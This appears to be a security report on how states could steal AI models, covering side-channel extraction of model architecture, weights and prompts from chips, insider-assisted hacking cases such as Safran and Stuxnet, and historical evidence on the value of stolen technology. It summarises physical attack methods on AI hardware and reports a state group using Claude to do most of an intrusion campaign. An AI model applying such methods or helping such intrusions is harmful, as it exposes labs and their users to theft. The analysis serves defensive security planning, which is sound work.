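Passive leakage can reveal a model's architecture, its weights or the text it handles. In *CSI Neural Network* (2018), Batina, Bhasin and colleagues recovered the architecture and weights of small networks running on microcontrollers, the simple chips found in household appliances. GPUs are harder to read because they do thousands of calculations at once, while microcontrollers carry out one operation after another.

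The architecture is the easier part to recover, because each layer of a network uses the chip differently and leaves a visible pattern in the signal. *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2021) recovered the full structure of well-known image networks, some with about 100 layers, from a magnetic sensor on a GPU's power cable. In *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) attacked Google's Edge TPU, a small AI chip for use outside data centres. They removed the fan and heat sink and placed a probe over the most active spot on the chip. They then ran candidate versions of the first layer on the device, kept the one whose signal best matched the unknown model's, and moved on to the next layer. They recovered the layers' types and sizes with 99.91% accuracy on networks with up to about 25 million weights, but did not recover any of the weights.

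By 2026 an attacker no longer had to open the computer. The team behind the GPU covert channel put an antenna and a receiver in a backpack and recorded five models of gaming GPU. Their paper, *Peering Inside the Black-Box* (Xiao, Feng and colleagues, 2026), reports that from a metre away the system identified the correct layer type for 97.6% of the signal and got 94.0% of the layers' settings right. At five metres the figures for one of the GPUs were 86.7% and 81.7%, and at seven metres the method largely failed. A concrete wall made little difference, and the average recording lasted 0.12 seconds.

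That would be long enough for someone walking past an office. But the system recognises only the types of layer and settings it was trained on, so it has trouble with unconventional designs, and a lab's most valuable architectural secret would probably be one of those.

Extracting weights takes far more work. Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023), in *BarraCUDA*, were the first to do it from a GPU this way. Their main target was the Jetson Nano, a small Nvidia computer for devices such as cameras and drones. They took off its heat sink, put a probe between two components on the circuit board and fed the network known random inputs. The GPU multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results one at a time. For each of about 35,000 possible values of a weight, the researchers predicted how many bits the next addition would switch and compared the predictions with the probe's recordings.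 The value that fitted best was the weight, and they used it to work out the next one.

The researchers recovered 9,564 weights and similar values from the first two layers of an image network that has millions. This took up to 20 million recordings, collected over ten days, and then about six minutes of computing per weight. At that rate, five million weights would take one machine 57 years, but the work is easy to divide among many. They couldn't afford to extract the whole network, but thought that a well-funded company or state could.

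In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) made the method more efficient by combining several signals that depended on the same weight. With a probe at the chip, they recovered all 288 weights in one layer of a two-layer network. In the best example, about 10,000 recordings were enough to find a weight.

The researchers also tried it on Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model with about a billion weights, running on a gaming GPU, with the antenna a metre away behind glass. They assumed they already knew seven weights in a group and searched for the eighth among 5,106 possible values. After two million recordings, the correct value ranked first in one test, fifth in another and twelfth in a third. They therefore identified one weight exactly, even with the other seven given, and they describe exploiting the leak at that range as "not yet practical".

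An eavesdropper who only wants to know what people discuss with a model needs much less data. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (October 2026), Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues held a probe to the underside of a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, while it ran the same Llama model. In 97.2% of cases, they could tell which of 50 medical and privacy-related words the model was producing. For words their system had not been trained on, the right word was among its 100 best guesses in 67% of cases, but never among the top five. They also reconstructed the gist of users' prompts, though these all followed one simple template. They had fixed the processor's speed and marked the relevant moment in each recording, which would be harder in a real attack, and they left GPUs to future work.

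### How far this is from a data centre

All of these experiments recorded one device running a trained model. A frontier model runs on many GPUs, so an attacker would need a probe for each one or a way to separate their signals. The Jetson Nano has one processing block of the kind that leaked, while the H100, a data-centre GPU from 2022, has more than 100. Removing a heat sink could make the chip overheat and shut down, which the operators would notice. A terabyte of weights at two bytes each is 500 billion values, about 50 million times as many as the experiment recovered from the Jetson Nano.

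Pankner, Gnad and colleagues recovered inputs from an Edge TPU in *Leaking at the Edge*, but they describe such hardware attacks as not feasible in data centres. That holds only while the building is secure. Mehmet Sencan, a security researcher quoted in Gizmodo's *How to Steal an AI Model Without Actually Hacking Anything*, says anyone using a server that isn't physically secured has to assume that attackers can extract the model's architecture.

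States may also be well ahead of published research. Bell's engineers read messages from across a street 42 years before van Eck's demonstration. But better analysis can't recover a signal that has disappeared into the noise. A state would probably still need equipment very close to the chips to get the weights, and someone with that access would do better to copy the files.

### Shielding, distance and their costs

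The three remedies Bell Labs suggested in the 1940s are still the main ones. Shielding encloses the equipment in metal, filters remove stray signals from the power and signal lines, and masking hides the signal among others. Bell's shielded machine had to be almost completely enclosed, so it trapped heat and was difficult to operate and repair. A modern AI cluster produces far more heat, and every opening for cooling, power or data cables is a possible gap in the shield.

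Metal shielding would stop the leakage that the *Kraken* experiments measured from a metre away, but it can't stop someone who is already inside with a probe. It also failed to block the magnetic version of the GPU covert channel, which worked from inside a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves. That channel's range was only 35 cm, though, so half a metre of empty space around the cage would have defeated it.

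Running dummy models alongside a real one masks its signal but slows the real model down. Disguising the numbers inside each calculation also takes extra computation. For a lab that spends $1 billion a year on computing, a 5% slowdown would cost $50 million a year. Jamming the signal with radio noise avoids the slowdown but can disrupt the office Wi-Fi.

Keeping eavesdroppers at a distance takes land but no new equipment. In the 1950s, American code centres had to either control the space for 200 feet in every direction, run at least ten teleprinters at once, or get a waiver. According to the NSA's history, the 200-foot figure was arbitrary, chosen because it was the largest zone most sites could maintain. A 200-foot zone around a single point covers almost three acres, which is affordable for a rural data centre but not for an office in San Francisco. A lab with such an office can at least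 move its GPU workstations away from walls it shares with other tenants and keep its most sensitive models off those workstations.

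## How people make cyber operations possible

An employee can be useful to a foreign intelligence service without stealing anything, by helping its hackers get into the company's network and stay there. People can supply four things that a remote attacker often lacks: knowledge of the network, credentials, a way to introduce code, and a way across an air gap.

An insider can tell hackers where the valuable files are, what software the machines run and what the security team has noticed. Hackers can learn some of this by exploring the network themselves, but that leaves traces. An IT manager at the French engine maker Safran allegedly told Chinese intelligence about his company's security warnings as they came up.

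Credentials are the passwords, keys and login approvals that prove a user's identity to a system. In July 2025 police in São Paulo arrested João Nazareno Roque, who worked in IT at C&M Software, a company that connects smaller banks to Brazil's central bank. Police said he had admitted selling his credentials to criminals for 5,000 reais and accepting another 10,000 to run commands for them, about $2,800 in total. The thieves took roughly $100 million from one of C&M's clients.

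A person can get code past a company's email filters by plugging a drive into a computer, as a second Safran employee allegedly did. Code can cross an air gap only if someone or something carries it in. The best-known example is Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz.

### Two employees at Safran

The US Department of Justice's indictment *United States of America v. Zhang Zhang-Gui* (2018) charges ten people over a hacking campaign from 2010 to 2015. Prosecutors allege that the hackers wanted data on a turbofan engine for airliners while a Chinese state-owned company was developing a similar one. Two of the defendants were officers in the MSS's Jiangsu bureau, where Xu Yanjun also worked. Two others were Chinese employees of a French manufacturer with an office in Suzhou. The indictment doesn't name the manufacturer, but IndustryWeek's *US Indicts 10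 Chinese Over Scheme to Steal Aerospace Tech* noted that Safran had an office there and was developing an engine with GE Aviation.

In November 2013 an MSS officer met Tian Xi, a product manager, at a restaurant in Suzhou. Later that month the officer told Tian he would bring him "the horse", meaning Trojan horse malware, that evening. He suggested that Tian take "the Frenchmen" out to dinner so that the officer could pretend to run into them. In December the officer asked Tian three times whether he had planted the malware. Tian infected a company laptop from a USB drive on 25 January 2014 and texted the officer, "The horse was planted this morning." This step took two months even though Tian was cooperating.

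Gu Gen managed IT infrastructure and security at the same office. On 17 January he told the officer that the company was warning staff about a fake email from senior management. The officer asked his colleague Chai Meng about it, learned that Chai's group had sent a fake email, and told Gu. Gu could tell the hackers whether anyone had become suspicious of a phishing email, which hackers usually have to guess.

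On 19 February a company computer contacted a web domain that the hackers controlled. American investigators noticed and alerted the French authorities. A week later Safran asked Gu to look into the domain, not knowing that he was one of the hackers' sources. Gu told the MSS officer, who texted Chai to ask whether it concerned his group. Within hours, someone had logged in to the hackers' account and deleted the domain.

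These are allegations against defendants who are presumed innocent, as the US Department of Justice's *Chinese Intelligence Officers and Their Recruited Hackers and Insiders Conspired to Steal* notes, and none is known to have stood trial. But the indictment's account of the two men's help is unusually specific, because it quotes dated messages that match the activity on the network. What their help achieved is much less clear, because the steps listed for Safran don't include the theft of any particular file.

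### How Stuxnet spread

Stuxnet attacked industrial controllers, the small computers that operate valves and motors in a plant. Most experts believe the United States and Israel made it, although neither has acknowledged this, according to Iran International's *New Revelations Shed More Light On Sabotage Of Iran Nuclear Program*. The controllers at Natanz were not connected to the internet, but engineers programmed them from Windows computers running Siemens software called Step 7.

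The earliest known version of Stuxnet depended on those engineers. McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues found in *Stuxnet 0.5* that it spread only by infecting Step 7 project files. When someone plugged a removable drive into an infected computer, the malware infected any project files on the drive. An engineer who then opened one of those files on another computer infected that computer too. Once the malware reached the right controllers, it closed valves on the centrifuges while playing back normal readings it had recorded earlier. Someone submitted a copy to a malware-scanning service in November 2007.

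Versions from 2009 and 2010 changed the speed of the centrifuges instead. They could also spread by themselves across a local network, and the 2010 versions used a Windows flaw that let them run from a USB drive as soon as someone viewed its contents.

Each copy of these later versions kept a record of the computers it had passed through. Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* used 3,280 copies to trace about 12,000 infections to five organisations with a presence in Iran. Kaspersky's *Stuxnet* (2014) identified four of them as Iranian industrial automation companies and the fifth as probably Kalaye Electric, the main manufacturer of Iran's centrifuges. The attackers had therefore started with companies that supplied Iranian industry. The records don't show which of them, if any, carried the malware into Natanz.

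The attackers may have reached some of these suppliers remotely. The first recorded infection came about 12 hours after the programmers finished that version, which Kaspersky thought was too soon for a USB drive to have reached Iran. Symantec cautions that a wrongly set clock could have distorted such times.

Schneier's *More on Stuxnet* quotes an argument that this indirect route is the best way into a heavily protected site. Contractors have weaker security than the plant they serve, and sooner or later they bring their laptops and USB sticks on site. They don't need to know they are carrying malware. The air gap at Natanz blocked network traffic, but the plant couldn't operate without people who carried files across it, which is presumably why Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2017) lists an emphasis on air gaps among the responses that misunderstood the attack.

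### The engineer recruited by Dutch intelligence

Some accounts say that the first delivery to Natanz involved a recruited person. In September 2019 Yahoo News and the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* reported that the AIVD, the Dutch intelligence service, had recruited an engineer at the request of the CIA and Mossad. In January 2024 *de Volkskrant* identified a different person as the engineer.

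| | Reports in 2019 | *De Volkskrant* in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer | An unnamed Iranian | Erik van Sabben, a Dutchman with an Iranian wife |
| Reason to be at Natanz | Technician for a company the AIVD had set up | Installing equipment; he worked for a transport company in Dubai |
| How the malware got in | A USB drive, perhaps by way of another engineer's computer | Probably a water pump he installed, or a USB drive |
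| Date | About September 2007 | 2007 or 2008, depending on the summary |

In the 2019 version, reported in NL Times' *Netherlands played crucial role in sabotaging Iran's nuclear program*, the AIVD set up two companies to get the engineer into the plant, each with Iranian employees and a believable work history. The Iranians distrusted one company, but the other won installation work at the plant. The engineer visited several times and collected information about the control systems, which the Americans and Israelis used to adapt the malware before he brought it in. Dark Reading's *Iranian 'Mole' Carried Stuxnet to Iranian Nuclear Facility* adds that he may have infected the system of another engineer, who then unknowingly delivered the malware.

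Curaçao Chronicle's *Dutch man sabotaged Iranian nuclear program without Dutch government's knowledge* reports that the AIVD, a Dutch intelligence service, recruited Van Sabben in 2005 because he was an engineer with business and family in Iran. It was unclear whether he knew what he was delivering. The Dutch services apparently knew they were helping to sabotage the nuclear programme, but not that Van Sabben was bringing in Stuxnet. "The Americans used us," one source said. *De Volkskrant* spoke to dozens of people for its 2024 story, including 19 who worked for the Dutch services.

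Summaries of the story also differ on when the Dutch engineer carried out the sabotage and how long afterwards he died in a motorcycle accident in Dubai. Curaçao Chronicle dates the sabotage to 2008 and the accident to two weeks later, while DutchNews.nl's *Dutch engineer carried out Iranian nuclear sabotage* (2024) dates the sabotage to 2007 and the accident to two years later. Either sabotage date would fit the early version of Stuxnet, which existed by November 2007 and could infect computers until July 2009.

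The water pump is the weakest part of the account. Langner objected that "a water pump cannot carry a copy of Stuxnet", according to SecurityWeek's *Dutch Engineer Used Water Pump to Get Billion-Dollar Stuxnet Malware Into Iranian*. An engineer installing a pump might also bring a laptop or software to set it up, but that is a guess. Langner noted at the time that a 2012 book by the American journalist David Sanger offered another explanation, that Siemens carried the malware across the air gap.

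No government has settled the matter. Michael Hayden, who headed the CIA at the time, told *de Volkskrant* that he couldn't confirm the pump story because the information was still classified. In his answers to parliament, published in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Van Nispen* (2024), the Dutch interior minister declined to discuss the "alleged" Dutch involvement. Wouter Scherpenisse, a cybersecurity researcher quoted in Erasmus School of Law's *The Stuxnet Operation*, warned that nobody can be certain the AIVD took an active part.

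The AIVD had probably recruited someone who could enter Natanz, because many sources over several years agreed on that. They may have been wrong about who he was and how he delivered the malware. According to Babel's *The failure of Iran's nuclear program in 2007*, the version released in 2009 no longer needed an agent inside. If so, the attackers used a recruited person to get into the plant once and then managed without one, perhaps using what he had told them about its systems.

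### Peter Williams and the stolen exploits

An insider can also supply an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw, often to take control of a device. Trenchant, a unit of the American defence contractor L3Harris, develops exploits for the US government and its allies. Peter Williams, an Australian who was its general manager, stole eight exploit components over three years and sold them to a Russian broker. Uren (2025) identifies the broker as Operation Zero and reports that Williams had previously worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency.

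Williams pleaded guilty in October 2025 to two counts of theft of trade secrets. On 24 February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison and three years of supervised release, and ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million, a house and luxury goods. The US Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* reports that the sales were worth up to $4 million in cryptocurrency and cost his employer $35 million. The written contracts he signed with the broker included regular payments for continuing support.

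The broker openly advertises the Russian government as a customer, so the exploits probably reached a Russian service, but the plea doesn't establish this, or that any service had recruited Williams. The US attorney said the tools would have let Russia access "millions of digital devices". Such an exploit works against any organisation that runs the affected software, until its maker fixes the flaw. A dishonest manager at a defence contractor could therefore help hackers break into an AI company where he had never worked.

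### The offer to a Tesla employee

In July 2020 Egor Kriuchkov, a Russian, contacted a Russian-speaking employee at Tesla's battery factory in Nevada. He flew to the United States and took the employee and some colleagues on a trip to Lake Tahoe. Then he offered the employee $500,000, later raised to $1 million, to put malware on Tesla's network. His associates planned to steal data and demand a ransom. They also wanted the employee to describe the network so they could adapt the malware to it.

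The employee told Tesla, which informed the FBI, and agents recorded later meetings. Kriuchkov pleaded guilty in 2021 to conspiring to damage a protected computer. A judge sentenced him to the ten months he had already spent in custody, and the United States deported him. Prosecutors treated the plot as a crime for profit and did not accuse a government of directing it.

RAND assumes a total budget of one million dollars for an OC3 operation, which is one at the level of a cybercrime syndicate. A gang willing to spend that much on one employee evidently thought this would be easier, or at least more reliable, than breaking in without help. But the price of an insider varies. Roque allegedly sold his help for less than a three-hundredth of what the Tesla employee turned down. Raising salaries would therefore not protect a company from someone who sells access cheaply, perhaps without understanding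 what the buyers will do with it.

### Can hackers reach hardened targets without insiders?

The Safran indictment is also evidence that hackers often don't need an insider. It lists 13 victim companies but describes insiders at only one. At an Arizona aerospace company, a phishing email got the hackers' malware onto the network in May 2012, and they had access to one of the company's servers for 11 months. To get into a San Diego technology company, they broke into the Australian firm that managed its web addresses and redirected those addresses. They then put malware on about 40 of the San Diego company's systems.

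The bureau seems to have tried phishing and inside help at Safran at the same time, rather than turning to Tian only after phishing failed. The MSS officer had been meeting Tian since November, two months before Gu reported that the company had warned its staff about a fake email the hackers had sent.

Other states and groups have broken into large organisations without any known insider. According to a 2018 US Department of Justice indictment, members of the Chinese group APT10 sent emails that appeared to come from legitimate senders but carried malicious attachments. The campaign reached more than 45 technology companies and US government agencies. In 2020 Russia's foreign intelligence service hid malicious code in an update to network management software from SolarWinds, an American company. About 18,000 customers installed the update, and the hackers then broke into nine federal agencies.

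In 2023 Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge logins without needing passwords and read the emails of senior American officials, including the commerce secretary. A US government review board reported in 2024 that Microsoft still didn't know how the hackers had obtained the key, so an insider can't be entirely ruled out, but there is no evidence of one.

Hackers therefore don't need a person's help to reach systems connected to the internet, even at companies that spend heavily on security. For isolated systems, they need someone to carry the code across the gap, but that person can be a contractor who knows nothing about it. Recruiting someone mainly makes the operation more reliable. A worm may take months to reach the right computer, while a source can report whether the malware is running and warn the hackers about an investigation.

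Public records may understate how often insiders help. A laptop infected on purpose can look much the same to investigators as one infected by accident. In the Safran case, the evidence against Tian and Gu came largely from their text messages with the MSS. A company that found only the malware might have concluded that an employee had unknowingly used an infected USB stick.

### AI systems that find software flaws

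AI could make it easier to break in without help. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model, Claude, to attack about 30 organisations, with Claude doing 80 to 90% of the work. The group succeeded in only a few cases, but it needed no insiders. In April 2026 Anthropic said a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious software flaws, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. A state with a comparable model would have less need to buy exploits from someone like Williams or to pay an employee to plug in a drive.

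Defenders can use the same abilities to fix their software. Anthropic initially gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations so that they could repair important programs before attackers had similar models. In the August 2025 final of a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, AI systems found 77% of the flaws the organisers had planted and correctly repaired 61%, at an average cost of about $152 per task. Bruce Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron argued in an essay that October that AI may favour attackers at first, but that companies could eventually use it to find and repair flaws continuously.

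If defenders do get ahead, intelligence services will rely more on people, as the GRU allegedly did when remote hacking failed. Fixing a flaw in an email program doesn't stop an employee from misusing a valid login. Better software would not have stopped Gu from telling the MSS about the investigation.

AI probably won't affect the four kinds of help equally. It could replace much of an insider's knowledge of the network, because an AI agent that gets in can map the network itself. New exploits also offer more ways to introduce code. Credentials will remain useful, since logging in with a real password attracts less attention than exploiting a flaw. An air gap is the hardest obstacle to overcome with better hacking alone, because an exploit has to reach a machine before it can run.

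Over the next few years, whether attackers need to recruit people may depend more on how quickly companies install security updates than on how quickly AI finds flaws. A company that updates its laptops overnight may still take months to update its door controllers or its data centre's cooling equipment. During that time, an attacker could study the published update, work out which flaw it fixes and exploit that flaw without recruiting anyone.

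## What stolen technology has been worth to the states that stole it

A state gains from a stolen secret only if someone at home can use it. Court cases usually establish what the thief took and sometimes what the victim lost, but rarely whether the recipient could use the stolen technology or how much time or money it saved. The victim's loss is a poor guide to the thief's gain. For example, Peter Williams's theft of exploits cost his employer many times what the Russian broker agreed to pay him.

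The best evidence on the thief's side comes from East Germany, because its spies' records survived the collapse of the state.

### East German industrial espionage

The Stasi, East Germany's security ministry, kept a database of the scientific and technical information its informants sent from the West. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017) uses it to estimate how much the information helped East German industry. The database lists 189,725 items from 1968 to 1989 and nearly 3,000 informants, many of them mid-ranking engineers. Half the informants supplied four items or fewer. The most prolific, codenamed Froebel, worked at the East German embassy in Washington and supplied 5,344.

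Stasi staff described each item with keywords such as "microelectronics" or "metallurgy" and passed it on to state companies and research institutes. Where possible, Glitz and Meyersson matched the 2,000 most common keywords to 16 industries. About 100,000 items had a keyword related to computers and electronics, three times as many as for chemicals, the next most targeted industry.

The two economists then compared each industry's total factor productivity in East and West Germany. This is the output an industry gets from a given amount of labour and capital, so it rises when a factory learns a better way to make something. They tested whether industries that received more stolen information over three years, relative to their output, narrowed the gap with West Germany more over the next three. They allowed for the size of the existing gap, patent applications in both countries (as a measure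 of ordinary research), lasting differences between industries and changes that affected all industries at once.

Each extra stolen item per million euros of output cut the ratio of West to East German productivity by about 4.8%. An increase of one standard deviation, or 1.4 items, cut it by nearly 7%. All of this came from faster growth in the East, since the thefts had no measurable effect on West German productivity.

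The published version of *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) estimates that, without the espionage, East German productivity relative to West German would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. The simulation in the 2017 version implied a difference of only about 6%, so the figure depends a lot on the method. Even with the espionage, West German productivity was still almost three times as high as East German in 1989. In electronics, the Stasi's main target, the ratio of West to East German productivity had grown from 4.8 in 1972 to 5.2 in 1989. The 2017 version estimates that it would have reached 6.6 without the stolen information.

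Most of the benefit came from a small number of items. From 1980 the Stasi graded much of what it received, and the items it rated "very valuable", under 3% of those graded, had by far the largest effect per item. Items with a low grade also seemed to help, while those rated "valuable" did not, so either the grades or the estimates are unreliable at that level of detail.

East Germany's spying looks extremely cheap for what it produced. Glitz and Meyersson calculate that it added about €4.6 billion to the country's output in 1988. The last head of the Stasi's foreign branch put its annual operating budget at 17.5 million East German marks plus 13.5 million West German ones. But that budget may not include salaries, and it covers only one year, while the gain took almost two decades of spying to produce.

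### Did the spying cause the improvement?

The Stasi didn't choose its targets at random, so industries that received more information might have developed differently anyway.

| Possible problem | How it would distort the estimate |
|---|---|
| Rapid West German innovation widened the gap and also gave informants more to steal | Espionage would look less useful than it was |
| The Stasi concentrated on industries that it expected to fall behind | Espionage would look less useful than it was |
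| The Stasi concentrated on industries that were about to catch up anyway | Espionage would look more useful than it was |

To deal with this, Glitz and Meyersson repeated the calculation using informants who were already active in 1970, whom the Stasi could not have placed in response to later developments. The estimated effect rose from 0.049 to 0.066. They also used the departure of productive informants, who might have retired or lost their jobs for reasons unrelated to the Stasi's plans. This gave an estimate of 0.121, which would be too high if West German counterintelligence had been most active in industries that were about to advance, but they found no sign of that.

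Finally, they checked whether the stolen information appeared to help 18 other developed countries, which never received it. None of them caught up with West Germany significantly faster in the industries the Stasi had targeted. This makes it unlikely that the main result is a statistical accident.

It is harder to know how far the result applies elsewhere. A Western embargo stopped East Germany from buying much advanced technology, so stolen information was probably worth more to it than it would be to a country that can import the product or hire the people who make it.

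### The cost to East Germany's own research

When the amount of stolen information rose by one standard deviation, East German patent applications later fell by about 0.16 per million euros of output, compared with an average of 0.31. Companies apparently did less of their own research when they could request stolen research from the Stasi. Meyersson said industrial espionage is "not a strategy to become a world leader," according to OODA Loop.

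By 1970 East German engineers had copied more than a dozen Western computers, including the IBM 360, which IBM had announced in 1964. By 1973 a company in Dresden was making 80 to 100 computers a year. In 1986 the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena asked the Stasi for documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip. Informants delivered them in 1988, and Zeiss presented a prototype that September, but East Germany never managed to mass-produce the chip.

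The historian Kristie Macrakis considers the whole programme a failure, partly because secrecy hindered good science. Her view is compatible with the economists' result, because the spying could have raised productivity in many ordinary factories and still failed at the project the leadership cared about most.

### The Soviet atomic bomb

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, joined the American bomb laboratory at Los Alamos in 1944 as part of the British delegation. In 1945 he gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. In January 1950 he confessed to giving the Soviets information about the design of nuclear weapons (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025).

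Theodore Hall, at 19 the youngest scientist on the project, offered the Soviets information about implosion, the method of setting off a plutonium bomb by squeezing the metal with ordinary explosives. Smithsonian Magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets* notes that he sent them vital secrets before Fuchs did. He was never prosecuted. Hall and Fuchs didn't know about each other, so Moscow could compare their reports to check for an American deception.

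Soviet scientists could clearly use the stolen material. They repeated many of the calculations and experiments, and on 29 August 1949 they tested a close copy of the American plutonium bomb. The biologist Max Perutz recalled in *Klaus Fuchs*, in the London Review of Books, that Western scientists were baffled that the Soviets had taken no longer to build a bomb than the Americans and their European colleagues.

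Estimates of the time saved are fairly close. A US congressional committee concluded in 1951 that the spies had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. The historian David Holloway estimates one to two years, and the Federation of American Scientists (1994) cites estimates of about two years for all the spies combined. The Soviets tested a lighter and more powerful bomb of their own design in 1951. That date fits these estimates, although the bomb's designers had by then learned from building the copy.

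The gap between the CIA's forecast and the first Soviet test greatly overstates how much time spying saved, because part of that gap was the CIA's own error. Weeks before the test, the CIA gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, according to MiGFlug's *The Spy Who Gave Stalin the Bomb*. That was four years too late. The Soviet Union had excellent physicists, and everyone knew after Hiroshima that such a bomb would work. The country also needed uranium and reactors to make plutonium, which stolen drawings could not supply.

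Stolen information can also waste the recipient's time. Most of what Fuchs passed on about the hydrogen bomb concerned an early design that the Americans later abandoned as unworkable. Soviet physicists worked on a similar design until 1954.

### Line X and the Farewell documents

In 1970 the KGB set up Directorate T, whose operating arm, Line X, collected Western research (Oleson, 2024, *Farewell Dossier*). Western governments learned the scale of this collection in 1981 from Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel whom French intelligence codenamed "Farewell". According to *Duping the Soviets* (Weiss, 1996), he photographed and handed over 4,000 KGB documents about the programme.

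A 1985 US government report included some of the Soviets' own estimates of what stolen technology had saved them. They believed that documents on the American F-18 fighter had saved their aviation and radar industries about five years of development and 35 million roubles. This is one of the few direct estimates of how much time a theft saved. But the estimates probably came from ministries that wanted more stolen documents, so they may be too high.

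Vetrov's documents also showed the Americans what the KGB still wanted. Weiss, who worked at the White House, proposed feeding flawed technology to Line X. He thought the plan would succeed even if the Soviets discovered it, because they would then "question and reject everything Line X collected" (quoted in Intel Today's *The FAREWELL DOSSIER*, 2025). The *New York Times* columnist William Safire later wrote that American sabotage had caused a huge explosion in Siberia, but nobody has produced independent evidence of it.

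A state that steals designs therefore has to test them, which uses up some of the time it hoped to save. It also needs experts good enough to notice a deliberate flaw, and a state with such experts has less need to steal.

### Chinese aircraft engines and airliners

Tom Lyons, a former CIA officer, told the US Senate that China had "core infrastructure built upon stolen American trade secrets" (Lyons 2026, *Written Testimony*). The results in civil aviation are less impressive. China's C919 airliner made its first commercial flight in May 2023, although its makers had hoped to deliver it in 2016. It uses engines from a joint venture between GE and Safran, two of the companies that Chinese intelligence targeted through hackers and employees it had recruited. The United States briefly suspended exports of these engines in 2025, when Chinese engineers were still testing a replacement.

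Theft may still have helped. In 2019 the security company CrowdStrike judged that stolen data had probably taken several years off the development of the Chinese engine. It based this partly on the design's resemblance to the Western engine. But two engines built for the same aircraft would look alike in some ways anyway, and nobody outside the programme knows how long development would have taken without the stolen data.

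China's military engines have followed a similar course. In 2019 The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* still described them as a serious weakness. By 2021 China was flying its J-20 stealth fighter with Chinese-made engines. China has made real but slow progress, and it is unclear how much of it came from theft.

Trade figures don't settle the question either. In *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, Kao and Tadepalli (2026) studied 129 publicly known cases in which the suspect country was China. They found no evidence that successful espionage raised Chinese exports in the industries concerned, but exports did rise in industries where the espionage had failed. Taken literally, this would mean successful theft harmed Chinese exporters, which is hard to believe. Kao and Tadepalli point out that China might instead use stolen technology to replace imports,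 a benefit that wouldn't show up in export figures.

### Knowledge that plans leave out

Much of what engineers know is tacit knowledge, skill they learned through practice and can't fully write down. A drawing of a turbine blade shows its shape, but not everything a foundry has learned about casting one without defects.

Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that this problem has grown as weapons have become more complex. Before the First World War, Germany could build a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*. A century later, China was struggling to match American fighters, despite spying on their makers. In War on the Rocks, they give the example of software, where a rate of 5.9 defects per 1,000 lines would mean 5,900 defects in a million-line program. A modern fighter's software runs to several million lines, and finding and fixing the dangerous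 defects takes experience with the whole aircraft.

States can answer this objection by recruiting skilled people as well as stealing plans. Early American industrial spies in Britain looked for workers who could run the new machines, and US chemical companies later caught up partly by hiring German chemists. China's Thousand Talents programme, which recruited scientists from abroad, had more than 7,000 participants by 2018. Most such moves are legal. Liang Mong-song, a former research executive at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, joined its Chinese competitor SMIC in 2017, and two years later SMIC was producing a much more advanced generation of chips.

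Abdul Qadeer Khan worked for a Dutch engineering firm that helped develop uranium centrifuges, and in 1975 he took designs and supplier contacts home to Pakistan. Pakistan could enrich uranium within a few years. Libya later bought designs and parts from Khan's network, but gave up its programme in 2003 without a working enrichment plant. It had much of the same information as Pakistan, but far fewer people who knew how to use it.

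A recruit brings only their own part of the skill, though. Liang could lead a team that already had factories and experienced staff. A jet engine depends on specialists in alloys, casting, cooling and testing, and a state would have to recruit many of them or train its own. *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, 2014 testimony published by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, attributed China's better weapons to improved manufacturing combined with foreign technology, some of it stolen. This partly agrees with Gilli and Gilli, who doubt that stolen secrets can replace manufacturing ability.

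### When theft pays

Stolen technology is most valuable to a recipient that is already nearly able to do the work itself. In the Stasi study, the effect was about six times as large in the industries closest to West German productivity as in those moderately far behind, and there was no clear effect in those furthest behind. The Soviet physicists who received Fuchs's reports were in a similar position to the leading East German industries.

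Stolen technology is also worth more when a small amount of information solves the main problem. Knowing that implosion worked, and roughly how, spared the Soviets a long search through alternatives. No single document would save that much work on an airliner. Stolen technology is worth even more if it can be used without a factory, as software can, including a trained AI model.

The value of stolen technology also depends on what the buyer needs. A government that badly wants a bomb will accept one that is heavy, expensive and handmade, as long as it works. An airline needs an engine that runs safely for thousands of hours and uses no more fuel than competing engines. Saving two years on a weapon may also be worth almost anything to a government at risk of war, while a company that saves two years on an engine may still be too late to sell it.

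In a fast-moving field, a state has to keep stealing to keep up, so it depends on sources that it can lose without warning. France expelled 47 Soviet officials in April 1983, after Vetrov's documents exposed Line X. A state that loses its sources after cutting back its own research has little to fall back on.

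## How often such operations are detected, and how often innocent people are accused

How long a state can rely on its sources depends on how quickly they are caught, and nobody knows how many are never caught. Even the totals for known spies depend heavily on how a spy is defined.

### Counts of known spies

PERSEREC, a research centre of the US Defense Department, has published the longest series of studies. *Americans Who Spied Against Their Country Since World War II* (Wood and Wiskoff, 1992) was meant to cover every American involved in espionage against the United States. *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2008) is based on files on 173 people, compiled largely from open sources. Coercion was rare, and among those who began spying after 1990, two-thirds had volunteered and 80% received no payment. Secrecy News, an American newsletter on government secrecy, noted that divided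 loyalties had become a more common motive, but that 65% of the spies were still native-born.

The recruitment cycle therefore describes a minority of the known cases. But volunteers may be easier to catch, because they have to approach a foreign service without knowing who is watching its embassy, and some have offered secrets to an undercover FBI agent. They could be a much smaller share of all spies than of known spies.

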